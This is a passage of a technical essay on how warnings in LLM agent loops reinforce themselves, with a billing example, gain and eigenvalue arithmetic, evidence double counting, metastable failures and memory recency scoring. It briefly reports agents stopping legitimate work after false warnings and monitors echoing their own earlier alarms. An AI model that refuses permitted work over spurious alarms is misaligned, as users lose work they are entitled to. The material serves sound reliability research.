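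The experimenters then changed the prompt to say that the draft was wrong and to warn against copying it. Accuracy still fell on most tests, but not on general knowledge questions. Next they looked only at attempts in which the model had itself correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In those attempts, the two Nemotron models recovered much of the lost accuracy and sometimes did better than with no draft at all. GPT-OSS-20B did not recover. On the 2024 edition of the competition, it solved 28.5% of problems after correctly rejecting the draft, against 51.9% when it had never seen one.

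Selecting the attempts in which a model checked well should make its results look better than usual, which strengthens the evidence that GPT-OSS-20B failed and weakens the evidence that the Nemotron models recovered. At least some models can recognise an error and still be influenced by it. A monitor might therefore correctly decide that an old warning no longer applies and still write its next report along the same lines, though the study did not test warnings.

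The effect can build up over several rounds. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous answer, its accuracy gradually declined. When it produced many independent answers and the most common one was chosen, accuracy rose. Training the model to start over after finding an error raised its accuracy on the 2024 problems from 17.5% to 40.6% when it was given one wrong draft, but on the 2025 problems the increase was only from 18.8% to 20.7%. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

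These results seem to conflict with another finding by Sinha and colleagues. When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Qwen3 models also reasoned in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, yet wrong drafts still made their results worse. The most likely explanation is that the models had to read the faulty text more closely in Cheng's experiment. The instructions there made them examine the draft, whereas their reasoning in Sinha's adding task did not refer back to their earlier answers. An agent's planner often has to read the log to do its job, so its situation is probably closer to Cheng's experiment, and reasoning may protect it less.

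Asking models to check more did not reliably help in the adding task either. Some models improved at first but then ran out of context because the checks took up so much space. Others made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

### A failed action and the message that reports it

Error messages are closer to warnings than wrong answers are, because they report a fault. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied what happens after an agent makes a faulty tool call. Scaffolds usually add both the failed call and the resulting error message to the context. Let *a* be the failed call, *C* the context before it, and *o* the error message. Gumaan measured

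*G* = log P(*a* | *C*) − log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*),

where P is the probability that the model writes the call. If the record of the failure works as intended, the call becomes less likely and *G* is positive. It was negative for all six models, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. When the comparison included only the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. In 19% of cases, the model's most likely output was now an exact copy of the call that had just failed. Before the failure this never happened.

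To separate the effect of the failed call from that of its error message, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral acknowledgement. Most of the effect remained, and the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of it. Making the message shorter or more informative made no detectable difference. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability of a repeat.

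Deleting the record of a model's errors can make it repeat them more often. In a trial with one small model on 24 tasks, 31% of failed actions were exact repeats of an earlier failure. When the scaffold deleted each failed step before the next attempt, the figure rose to 80%. The model always chose its most likely next token, so when the deletion restored the context that had produced a mistake, the model made the same mistake again. Some random variation in the output would weaken this effect.

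These models are tiny by current standards. Within each model family, the larger version showed a smaller effect, and Gumaan warns against extending the trend to models far outside the range tested. The results still show that a repeated action in a loop doesn't prove the model misread the warning about it. The text of the action may have influenced the model more than the warning did.

### Feedback that helps and feedback that stops helping

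Text returned to a model is not always harmful. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) built a scaffold called VeriHarness in which ordinary code checks each proposal and the model never approves its own work. The model had to plan up to four commands to win a small text adventure. The game engine ran the plan, and if it failed, the model received feedback and tried again, for up to four calls in total. The model played each of 50 games under four kinds of feedback.

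More detailed error feedback helped two models solve more games, mainly by listing commands they could use instead. With only the game's raw error message, such as a statement that a command was not allowed, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 14 games and Llama-3.1-8B solved 8. Adding the location of the error and the rejected command raised these figures only to 18 and 9. When the feedback also listed up to 12 commands allowed at that point, the models solved 36 and 29. They solved 35 and 29 when the same information was written in ordinary prose.

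The model saw its rejected plan on every retry, in all four conditions. A failed attempt in the context therefore doesn't prevent recovery if useful new information comes with it. More attempts didn't make up for the lack of that information on a subset of 15 games, where the models with raw error messages solved no more games with eight calls than with four.

The conditions were favourable, since few real systems can list every valid next step. Validators can also miss faults. In a small coding test, one of the 15 programs passed the check available to the scaffold but failed a hidden one, so no kind of feedback could have led the model to fix it.

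Feedback from another model had more mixed results in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026), which describes a system that lists the weaknesses of scientific papers. Four agents each write a list, and a judge model scores each list for depth, originality, usefulness and coverage. If the average score is too low, the agent receives the judge's criticisms and revises its list.

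With GPT-4o mini in every role, one round of criticism raised 15 of the 16 scores. A second round lowered every score for three of the four agents, while the fourth, which extracted weaknesses that a paper's authors admit, kept improving. The agent that compared papers with related work lost at most 0.14 points out of 10 and still finished above where it started, but the one acting as a peer reviewer ended below its starting point on three of its four scores. The judge was scoring revisions of work it had criticised, which might have biased it in favour of the revisions, so the declines are slightly stronger evidence than their size suggests.

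After one round of criticism, agents using a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, found 53.8% of a paper's known weaknesses, down from 66.5%. The share of their listed weaknesses that matched known ones rose from 36.6% to 44.8%. Al Azher and colleagues think the criticism made the agents refine the points they already had instead of looking for new ones.

The most important difference between these two kinds of feedback is probably what they add to the context. The game engine ran the plan and returned facts the model didn't have. The judge mostly reread material and gave an opinion, much as the Pokémon critic judged the player from the same context. The game also had a clear end, because a plan either won or didn't, whereas a critic can nearly always suggest another improvement.

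An outside source is not enough by itself. The raw error messages in VeriHarness were accurate and came from the game, but most games remained unsolved. The two studies used different tasks, models and measures of success. Neither study compared a validator with a critic on the same task, so the explanation fits the results but remains untested.

### Tests that come closer to warnings

The closest thing to a test of self-reinforcing alarm is research on expressions of distress. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models unsolvable puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model rated the most negative emotional language in each reply from 0 to 10. For Gemma 3 27B, the average score rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth. Over 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached a score of at least 5, compared with under 1% for every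 model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

Two further experiments showed that the rejections were needed to start the rise and that the model's own earlier replies made it much larger. When the user said something like "Continue" instead of rejecting the answer, the scores stayed flat. When the rejections continued but a placeholder replaced the model's earlier replies, the average rose only from 1.7 to 3.4. By the fifth turn, about 14% of replies scored 5 or more, compared with about 80% when the model could see its earlier replies.

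This comparison is missing for the vending agent. It still doesn't show that the alarmed language itself caused the damage, because hiding a reply also hides the failed solution in it. Soligo and colleagues also found that this tendency depends on training. After training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies, the share of Gemma's replies that scored 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%.

A model's language can become more alarmed without its work getting worse. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), repeated rejection increased signs of frustration and rule-breaking, but the model did no worse on a separate task of correcting arithmetic errors.

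Other experiments show that models do respond to individual warnings. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an explicit safety warning in the prompt reduced unsafe actions for most models, though by varying amounts. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), one model monitored a conversation for signs of manipulation and warned another model taking part in it. The second model followed the advice very closely, and a full explanation worked better than a fixed risk notice. Warnings can also do harm. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026), false warnings stopped agents from doing legitimate work. In all three studies, the warnings came from outside the agent that read them.

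The evidence on severity and repetition is weaker. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) compared hostile messages that grew worse with ones that stayed at the same level. The models clearly withdrew from the conversation in 11 of 96 escalating cases and 1 of 64 constant ones. But the two sets of messages differed in other ways, and they came from a user, not from the model's own errors or warnings. Gumaan varied how often a failure was reported and found that a repeat was more likely after two or three failures than after one, but each extra error message came with another copy of the failed call.

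A limited search found no published experiment that feeds an agent its own warnings while varying how many there are or how severe they sound, though it may have missed one. The experiments with wrong answers can't substitute for one because they measure accuracy, not how many new warnings each old one produces. Accuracy may not predict that number, since a model that copies a wrong answer still gives only one answer, while the watcher in the billing example writes a separate warning for every troubling line it reads.

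## When a loop grows and when it dies out

In the billing example, one warning at 10:05 had become two by 10:15. Whether such a loop keeps growing depends mainly on its loop gain, *R*, the average number of new warnings that one warning causes in one trip round the cycle. If each warning causes *R* more, a single warning leads to *R*² warnings after two trips and *R*ⁿ after *n* trips.

### The threshold at one

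When *R* is below 1, each generation of warnings is smaller than the last, and the expected total over the life of the loop is finite:

*T* = 1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + …

Multiplying *T* by *R* gives the same sum without its first term, so *RT* = *T* − 1 and *T* = 1/(1 − *R*). The total is 2 warnings when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A loop can therefore waste a lot of work before it dies out, and it may never die out, because real faults keep adding warnings. If *R* is 0.9 and one real fault occurs on every trip, the agent will eventually receive ten warnings per trip, nine of them echoes.

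When *R* is above 1, the expected number of warnings grows on every trip around the loop. In the billing example *R* is 2, because each warning adds a planner line and the watcher then reports both the warning and the line. The count reaches four at 10:25 and 64 at 11:05. The growth must eventually stop, perhaps because the context fills up, every warning already has the highest severity, or the run reaches a limit.

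*R* is an average, so chance matters while there are few warnings. Suppose the number of new warnings each warning produces follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with an average of 1.1. A loop that starts with one warning then has about an 82% chance of dying out, even though its gain is above the threshold. A developer who triggers one fault and sees the warnings stop has therefore learned little about whether the loop can grow.

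### Two parts that are each safe alone

The billing loop is easy to analyse because its rules are fixed. A more realistic pair of components would respond only some of the time. Suppose each watcher warning causes on average 0.6 new warnings and 0.5 worried planner notes, and each planner note causes 0.5 warnings and 0.6 notes. If *w* is the number of warnings and *p* the number of notes, then after one trip

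*w*′ = 0.6*w* + 0.5*p*

*p*′ = 0.5*w* + 0.6*p*.

A developer who tested the watcher without the planner would see a gain of 0.6 and an average of 2.5 warnings per trigger. The planner alone would look just as safe. Together they grow:

| Trips | Warnings | Planner notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 2.14 |
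| 20 | 3.36 | 3.36 | 6.73 |

The four numbers in the equations form a matrix, and its largest eigenvalue, 1.1, is the gain of the whole system. If the loop starts with ten warnings and ten notes, there are eleven of each after one trip. Their proportions stay the same, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which both numbers grow. The matrix also has a smaller eigenvalue, 0.1, so the difference between the two numbers shrinks to a tenth on every trip. Any starting mix therefore soon becomes nearly even and then grows by 10% a trip.

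The table also shows that monitoring only one component can be misleading. The number of warnings falls at first and doesn't exceed its starting value until the eighth trip, although the total rises throughout.

For any two components whose own gains are below 1, the loop between them grows if the product of their cross effects exceeds the product of their safety margins. Here the cross effects multiply to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the margins to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the loop grows. Halving one cross effect lowers the first product to 0.125, and the loop dies out. A designer can therefore stop the growth by weakening one connection, without changing how either component responds to its own output.

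*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) applies the same reasoning to false statements passing among any number of agents. Its threshold is a spectral radius of 1, the spectral radius being the size of a matrix's largest eigenvalue. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted a related model to experiments in which they planted one false claim in a group of LLM agents. In their model, β is the chance that one agent's output leads a connected agent to rely on the claim in the next round, and δ is the share of agents that abandon the claim each round. If *A* is the matrix recording which agents read which others, the claim spreads at first when

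β × (spectral radius of *A*) > δ.

Across four ways of connecting the agents, the fitted β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, while δ never exceeded 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim once they had adopted it. By the end, the fitted share of agents relying on it was between 82% and 100%. The curves closely matched the observed spread, but Xie and colleagues had chosen β and δ for each arrangement to achieve that match. The model also counts the agents that rely on one claim, not the warnings they write.

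The spectral radius can also be misleading. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) used it to rank three arrangements of agents by how much error each should accumulate. The chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next, was predicted to be the most stable, but over 100 trials it accumulated about twice as much error as the other two. Most of the error came from new random deviations by individual agents, and the spectral radius describes only what happens to a deviation once it exists. Three arrangements are a small sample, but the distinction matters for warnings too. A low loop gain does not help much if a watcher keeps raising new false alarms.

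Late corrections can make even a balancing loop unstable. Suppose a component overcorrects by subtracting 120% of the error it reads. If it reads the current error, the error shrinks to a fifth of its size and changes sign at each step. If it reads the error from one step earlier, the error swings back and forth, and the swings grow by about 10% a step. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) derives thresholds for this kind of instability in groups of agents, but its analysis is exact only for the linear equation it assumes.

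### One observation counted four times

A loop can do harm with only a few warnings if the reader treats each one as new evidence. Suppose a planner assigns a 10% probability to the billing service failing, then learns of one timeout. A timeout is three times as likely when the service is failing as when it is healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

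Now suppose the timeout reaches the planner four times, as an error line, a warning, a line in a summary and a reason in an older note. If the planner treats the four reports as independent, it multiplies by 3 four times:

(1/9) × 3⁴ = 81/9 = 9.

The planner first rated a failure as unlikely and now gives it a 90% probability (odds of 9 to 1), even though nothing has happened to the billing service since the first report.

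Engineers who combine readings from sensor networks call this problem data incest. Suppose one station sends its estimate of an aircraft's position to a second, which combines it with its own reading and sends the result back. If the first station treats the returned estimate as independent, it counts its own reading twice. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) applies the term to online reviews, where people read opinions that their own earlier opinions helped to form, and attributes the problem to loops in how information is exchanged. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) gives a formula for the faulty method, in which the neighbours' beliefs are multiplied together and the result is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This would be correct if the neighbours had no evidence in common.

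In belief propagation, a method for computing probabilities by passing messages around a network, a node's message to a neighbour combines everything the node has received except what that neighbour sent. This stops information from going straight back to its sender. On a network without loops, that is enough to prevent all double counting, and the answers are exact. If the network has loops, a message can still come back by a longer route, so the answers are only approximate. In the billing example, a planner that never repeated the watcher's warnings to the watcher could still return their content, because the summariser had put it into the state note.

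The correct rule is to count distinct observations. In the terms of *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), a new observation adds to the set of evidence and a relayed report does not. But Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no general method can tell the two apart from the text of the reports alone, since the same words could come from two people who each checked or from one who checked and one who copied.

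Bara also tested what happens when a calculation wrongly treats reports as independent, using reports that an LLM agent wrote from synthetic documents. The calculation gave a range for an unknown value. That range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports drawn from the same evidence. Merging reports that looked alike was a poor remedy, because the estimated number of separate groups changed by about 1.4 when only the way the reports were written changed, but by 0.04 when the true number of underlying sources changed fourfold.

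Counting each source only once can also be wrong, because a second report from the same source sometimes adds information. If the watcher tests the billing service twice, its two reports contain two observations. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured how well models handle reports that are neither fully independent nor copies. They gave each model six reports from two sources, stated that each report had a 65% chance of being right, and specified how much the reports from one source depended on each other. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as 3 independent reports if their errors are independent, as 1.70 or 1.27 at two intermediate levels of dependence, and as 1 if they are copies.

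Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right at both intermediate levels. Claude Haiku 5.5, running without extended reasoning, treated three copies as 2.9 independent reports. An instruction to count each source once reduced Haiku's error when dependence was high but increased it when dependence was low. It also made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because they followed it and discarded good evidence. Strong models can therefore do the arithmetic when told how the reports are related, but the planner in the billing example receives no such information.

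*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested older and smaller models without giving them the probabilities. The models read news reports that made false claims about invented people, then judged those claims. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. A note explaining that all the reports were reprints of one story reduced acceptance by Gemini 2.5 Pro from 76% to zero, but made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims. The apparent variety of sources therefore strongly affected Llama 3.2, and a log also appears to have several sources when the watcher and planner write under different names.

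### A failure that outlasts its trigger

Engineers who run large computer systems have long dealt with loops that outlast their original cause. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues, introduced a framework for metastable failures, in which a trigger pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the trigger is gone.

The standard example is a retry storm. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Some interference reduces its capacity to 600, so requests time out. The programs that sent them try again, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the timeouts continue because the load is still 1,400. The paper reports 22 metastable failures found in the public incident reports of 11 organisations.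 Such failures caused at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade.

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the retry storm to a model small enough to work through by hand. A server finishes three requests per round. When more than four requests are waiting, the excess times out and is retried, which adds up to three copies to the queue per round. If eight requests arrive at once and no new ones follow, the number waiting runs 8, 5, 5, 3, 1, 0 and the queue empties. If ten arrive, it runs 10, 7, 7, 7 and stays at 7 forever, because retries add three requests per round, as many as the server finishes.

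It also follows from the model that a system, including an agent, can have a metastable state only if some quantity in it depends, directly or indirectly, on its own earlier value. Without such a cycle, the output depends only on a fixed number of recent inputs, so the effect of any trigger eventually disappears. But a cycle is not enough by itself. Without the retries, the queue's length still depends on its earlier length, yet the queue always drains. So finding a path by which warnings can return is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that the agent will get stuck.

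*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces metastable failures to cycles in which each component's response, which would return it to normal, disturbs another component. A system can therefore fail even when each component behaves sensibly. In the paper's simulated retry storm, a server that could process 35 requests per step received 30 new ones, and unanswered requests were resent every four steps. The system recovered from one surge, but after a more severe one the backlog grew without limit, even though demand had returned to 30. Serving original requests before retries could prevent the failure without adding server capacity.

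Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* that adding retries lowers the everyday error rate, so a team that watches only that number will keep adding them. But more retries also make it easier for a small outage to become a retry storm. A team could misjudge log-reading watchers and cautious planners in a similar way, because they catch real faults in ordinary weeks and any loop they form appears only after an unlucky trigger.

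In the billing example, the trigger was gone before the watcher first ran. Repairing the billing service at 10:20 would not stop the warnings, because the service already works and only the agent's own lines are causing them. Bronson and colleagues recommend treating the sustaining loop as the root cause of a metastable failure, since many different triggers can start it. In the billing system, a slow reply or a mistyped order number could have started the same loop.

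The precautions could also make the warnings come true. Halving the batch size doubled the number of calls to the billing service, and a status check before each batch doubles it again. If the service limits how often customers may call it, the extra calls could cause real timeouts, giving the watcher new and accurate evidence of a problem that the warnings created.

An agent can also get locked in when it stops using a tool that has recovered, because an unused tool cannot produce the successes that would show it works. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tested how agents respond when 15% of their actions fail at random. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro eventually retried after 59% of these failures. GPT-OSS-20B never retried immediately, and smaller open models often abandoned a correct choice and began a wasteful search for another. When the tools could also change what they did, GPT-5.4 retried after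 only 44% of failures, since a failure might now mean that the tool had changed. These agents were responding to actual failures, with no warning loop involved. Persistent memory made retrying more stable under the hardest conditions in this test, although a store of old warnings could plausibly make an agent more reluctant to retry.

### Errors that stay in the context

So far, each warning has caused others on the next trip and then dropped out of the calculation. In a message history, old mistakes usually remain. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, describe this with a simple recurrence. Let *q*ₜ be the probability of a mistake at step *t*, let *q̄* be that probability when every earlier step was correct, and let *c* measure the effect of earlier mistakes. Then

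*q*ₜ ≈ *q̄* + *c*(*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₜ₋₁).

Moving on one step adds one more term, *cq*ₜ, to the right-hand side. Each value is therefore 1 + *c* times the one before, and

*q*ₜ ≈ *q̄*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹.

With an initial error rate of 1% and *c* at 0.05, the formula gives an error rate of about 11% at step 50. By step 96 it gives a rate over 100%, which is impossible, so the formula must fail before then.

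Liu and colleagues offer the recurrence only as intuition. They did not fit *c* or *q̄* to data, and they could not test the formula because their experiments did not record errors within a run. The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that the effects of mistakes simply add up, and that a mistake never loses its influence. Sinha and colleagues' results on an adding task support the formula's general direction, although the results from Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering suggest that *c* can be close to zero.

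In this recurrence, errors grow for any *c* above zero, because every mistake keeps affecting all later steps. If the influence of old mistakes faded by a fixed fraction on each step, errors would grow only if *c* exceeded that fraction. Xie and colleagues make the same comparison between β and δ, so how long a warning stays visible to its readers matters as much as how strongly they react to it.

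### Where the arithmetic stops fitting language

Linear models treat warnings as countable units with the same average effect, so that twice as many warnings have twice the effect. This assumption works well enough for server requests because they are much alike, and *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) can use queueing theory and simulation to predict when a service becomes vulnerable to a metastable failure. Warnings written in ordinary language are harder to count than requests.

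Line 7 of the billing log shares almost no words with line 1, its only source. Anyone estimating the loop gain must decide whether line 7 is a new warning or a paraphrase of an old one. Xie and colleagues note that an agent can also adopt a claim by relying on it without stating it, so matching words would miss some of the claim's spread. Metales and colleagues tested a standard detector of copied text, which caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. Varied wording can also make a repeated claim more likely to be accepted. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the false claims after three identical reports and 100% after three differently worded reports.

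A constant gain ignores saturation, which limits growth. Xie and colleagues include one such limit in their full model, where an agent that already relies on a claim cannot adopt it again, and drop it only to derive the threshold. Further repetition may even reduce acceptance. In the news experiment, Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the claims after three copies but only 44% after ten, while phi4 fell from 90% to 50%. Some of phi4's drop may come from answers that ran past the length limit and counted as rejections. Saturation can also make the number of warnings in a trace level off, when the context is full or every warning is already critical. A flat count may therefore mean that the loop has reached its ceiling and could start growing again as soon as someone clears the log.

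Gain also depends on a warning's content and on which component reads it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model more readily adopts an error that matches an answer it was already considering than an equally common error that doesn't. A message's claimed source also changes its influence, even if nothing in the conversation confirms the claim. A warning about timeouts might therefore spread quickly among components that were already considering a network fault, while a warning about a misspelt name might not spread.

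Averaging the gain over such different warnings can hide a growing loop. Suppose 90% of an agent's warnings cause 0.5 new ones each, the other 10% cause four each, and every new warning is on the same subject as the one that caused it. The average gain is 0.85, which suggests the warnings will die out, but those in the smaller group quadruple with each pass through the loop. Anyone estimating gain from traces would need to group the warnings by subject before averaging.

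## Recency and marking warnings as handled

The longer components treat an old warning as current, the more new warnings it can cause. Scaffolds usually manage this through recency weighting, which is any rule or model tendency that gives newer text more influence than older text. This usually works, since the latest report on a server is normally the best one, but it fails when an old warning carries a new date. A scaffold can also record which warnings each component has handled, but a simple record misses warnings that return in different words.

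### How an old warning comes to look new

Restating a warning gives it a new timestamp. In the billing example, line 6 is stamped 10:15, although the only failure happened at 10:01. A reader that sorts newest first will place it above line 5, the 10:09 report that a batch had gone through. The planner's ten-minute window is a crude form of recency weighting that gives full weight to everything inside the window and none to anything older. By 10:16 the window had dropped the failure and the successful retry, but it still included the restatements, which were a minute old.

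Summaries also lose the times of events. The summariser's first note, "Billing: one failed call, one active warning", gives no time. In the second note, the summariser wrote that the problem had continued since 10:05, which is when the watcher wrote its warning, and so turned one failed call into a lasting fault. Because the summariser replaces the note every cycle, the note always looks recent, even when its contents are old.

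A file that an agent loads at every start has a similar effect, because its old lines appear in each new context as if they were current. At the calligraphy business, one role confidently repeated an outdated line from such a file three times.

The model may also favour text near the end of its context, where scaffolds usually add new material. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that large models usually recall the end of their context better than the beginning, but it also describes a case where the opposite happened. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that the bias varies by model and task, and favours recent text in longer inputs.

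In strong models the effect now seems small. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the document containing an answer at five positions among 20 documents. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. Position made almost no difference for models that reasoned at length before answering. This test measured whether a model could find a fact, which is easier than choosing between two conflicting reports. Still, it suggests that with a strong model, the scaffold's rules for selecting text matter more than the text's position.

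### Retrieval that refreshes what it finds

An agent with a large store can't load all of it, so the scaffold scores the stored memories and loads the best ones. An influential scoring rule comes from Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who built a simulated town with 25 characters run by a language model. Their rule was

score = recency + importance + relevance,

with each term rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Relevance measures how similar a memory is to the current situation. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when it creates the memory. Recency falls by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the memory was last retrieved.

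Retrieving a memory refreshes it, because recency is measured from the latest retrieval. Before rescaling, a week-old warning that the agent has never retrieved has a recency of 0.995¹⁶⁸, or about 0.43. If the agent retrieved it an hour ago, its recency is 0.995. Each retrieval therefore makes the next more likely, creating a small reinforcing loop inside the store. The importance rating is set when the memory is created, so a warning that sounded serious would keep its high rating after someone repaired the fault.

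Refreshing is reasonable because an agent often needs the same memory several times during one task. But the agent may retrieve a warning about billing only because somebody mentioned billing, which isn't evidence that the warning is still true.

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) says that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. LangChain's *How to use a time-weighted vector store retriever*, a guide to a widely used toolkit for building agents, gives a simpler version:

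score = similarity + (1 − decay rate)^(hours since last access).

A more recent page, LangChain's *time weighted retriever*, also counts the hours since the last access and notes that frequently used items stay "fresh". Suppose the decay rate is 0.01 and two records each have a similarity of 0.7. A five-day-old warning that the agent retrieved an hour ago scores 1.69, so it ranks above a two-day-old correction that the agent has never retrieved, which scores 1.32.

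Mem0, which sells memory software for agents, offers recency weighting as an option for each project. The weighting multiplies a memory's relevance by up to 1.5 if the agent has used it recently, and by as little as 0.3 if it has gone unused. A recently used weak match can therefore outrank an older strong one, although the company says that strong matches still rank higher when they are old. For example, an idle memory with a relevance of 0.9 could fall to 0.27, while a recently used one with a relevance of 0.2 could rise to 0.30, provided that no minimum score had already excluded it.

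Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory* instead counts a memory's age from its creation, so retrieval doesn't refresh it. That stops the small loop inside the store, but it doesn't help with restated warnings, because each restatement is a new record with a new creation time. To rank restatements correctly, the scaffold would have to copy the original observation's time into every text derived from it.

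### When the newest report is the wrong one

A common way to settle contradictions is to believe the latest entry. *MemTxn* (2026), a design for agent memory, includes such a rule and makes clear that the rule goes by time order and does not establish what is true. In the billing log, the rule would select the 10:15 warning that billing is unreliable over the 10:09 report of an accepted batch.

Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, tested how six memory systems handle later statements that are false. They wrote long conversation histories for 12 invented users, averaging 52 sessions each, and inserted contradictions 10 to 45 sessions after the true facts. They checked whether each system answered correctly and whether it recognised the contradiction.

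| Memory system | Right answer | Recognised the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 26% | 25% |
| MemOS | 44% | 24% |
| LangMem | 19% | 21% |
| Letta | 22% | 20% |
| Mem0 | 19% | 15% |
| Memobase | 42% | 7% |

No system recognised more than about a quarter of the contradictions. *EMIR²* (2026) reports the same scores to four decimal places, so it probably repeats the result and shouldn't count as a second test. Memobase often kept the true fact without recognising the conflict. An agent's planner would then have a correct record about billing but no sign that another record disagreed.

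Retrieval was part of the problem, because the right memory appeared among the top three results only 29 to 57% of the time. The test also used a small model, GPT-5 mini, and covered personal facts, so we don't know how the same systems would treat contradictory warnings.

A warning may also go out of date without anyone contradicting it. In the billing log, line 5 reports an accepted batch without mentioning the warning. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict. In one of its examples, a user cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg, so the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best handled 55.2% of the questions correctly, though newer models may do better.

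A model can give an outdated answer even when its context includes an explicit correction. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When the context held the newest fact and three unrelated statements, two Qwen models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact lowered accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the models gave the obsolete answer.

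These errors came from relying on the older text, so stronger recency weighting might have prevented some of them. The obsolete answers often matched real-world knowledge and the corrections contradicted it, which probably made the errors more common. Even so, the result is a reason not to leave a handled warning in the context next to the note that cancels it.

### How visibility changes loop gain

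If a warning stays in view for *n* cycles, and some component restates it with probability *q* in each cycle, the warning causes *nq* new ones on average. If *q* is 0.15, an invented figure, that is 0.15*n* new warnings.

| Rule | Cycles in view | New warnings per warning |
|---|---|---|
| Long window | 8 | 1.20 |
| Shorter window | 5 | 0.75 |
| Marked after one read | 1 | 0.15 |

Only the long window puts the loop above the growth threshold of one. The growth is slow at first. If each warning can be restated in any of the next eight cycles, the number of new warnings eventually grows by a factor λ per cycle, where

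0.15(λ⁻¹ + λ⁻² + … + λ⁻⁸) = 1.

The solution is about 1.042, so the number of warnings doubles roughly every 17 cycles, or just under three hours in a system that runs every ten minutes. A half-hour test would probably miss this growth. Each warning leads to 0.90 new warnings if it stays in view for six cycles and 1.05 if it stays for seven, so growth starts at seven. A developer who lengthens the window slightly to catch slow faults could start the growth without noticing.

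Recency weighting can lower the gain if retrieving a warning doesn't reset its age. Suppose the chance that the agent restates a warning starts at 0.15 and falls by a fifth each cycle. The warning then causes an average of 0.62 new ones over eight cycles, and at most 0.75 however long it stays in the store. But if the agent retrieves the warning every cycle and each retrieval resets its age, the chance stays at 0.15. The average over eight cycles is then 1.2, the same as without recency weighting, and the loop grows.

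A warning in a file loaded at every start gets another chance to cause a new warning each session. Over 20 sessions, with the same 0.15 chance each time, it would cause three new warnings on average. The real chance depends on the model, the wording and how many similar warnings are already in the context, so a developer would have to estimate it from the agent's own traces.

### Marking a warning as handled

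Consumption marking records that a given reader has handled a warning, so that the scaffold doesn't present it to that reader as new. A simple version needs five states.

| State | What it means | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | A component has reported the warning, and this reader hasn't received it | The component that writes the warning |
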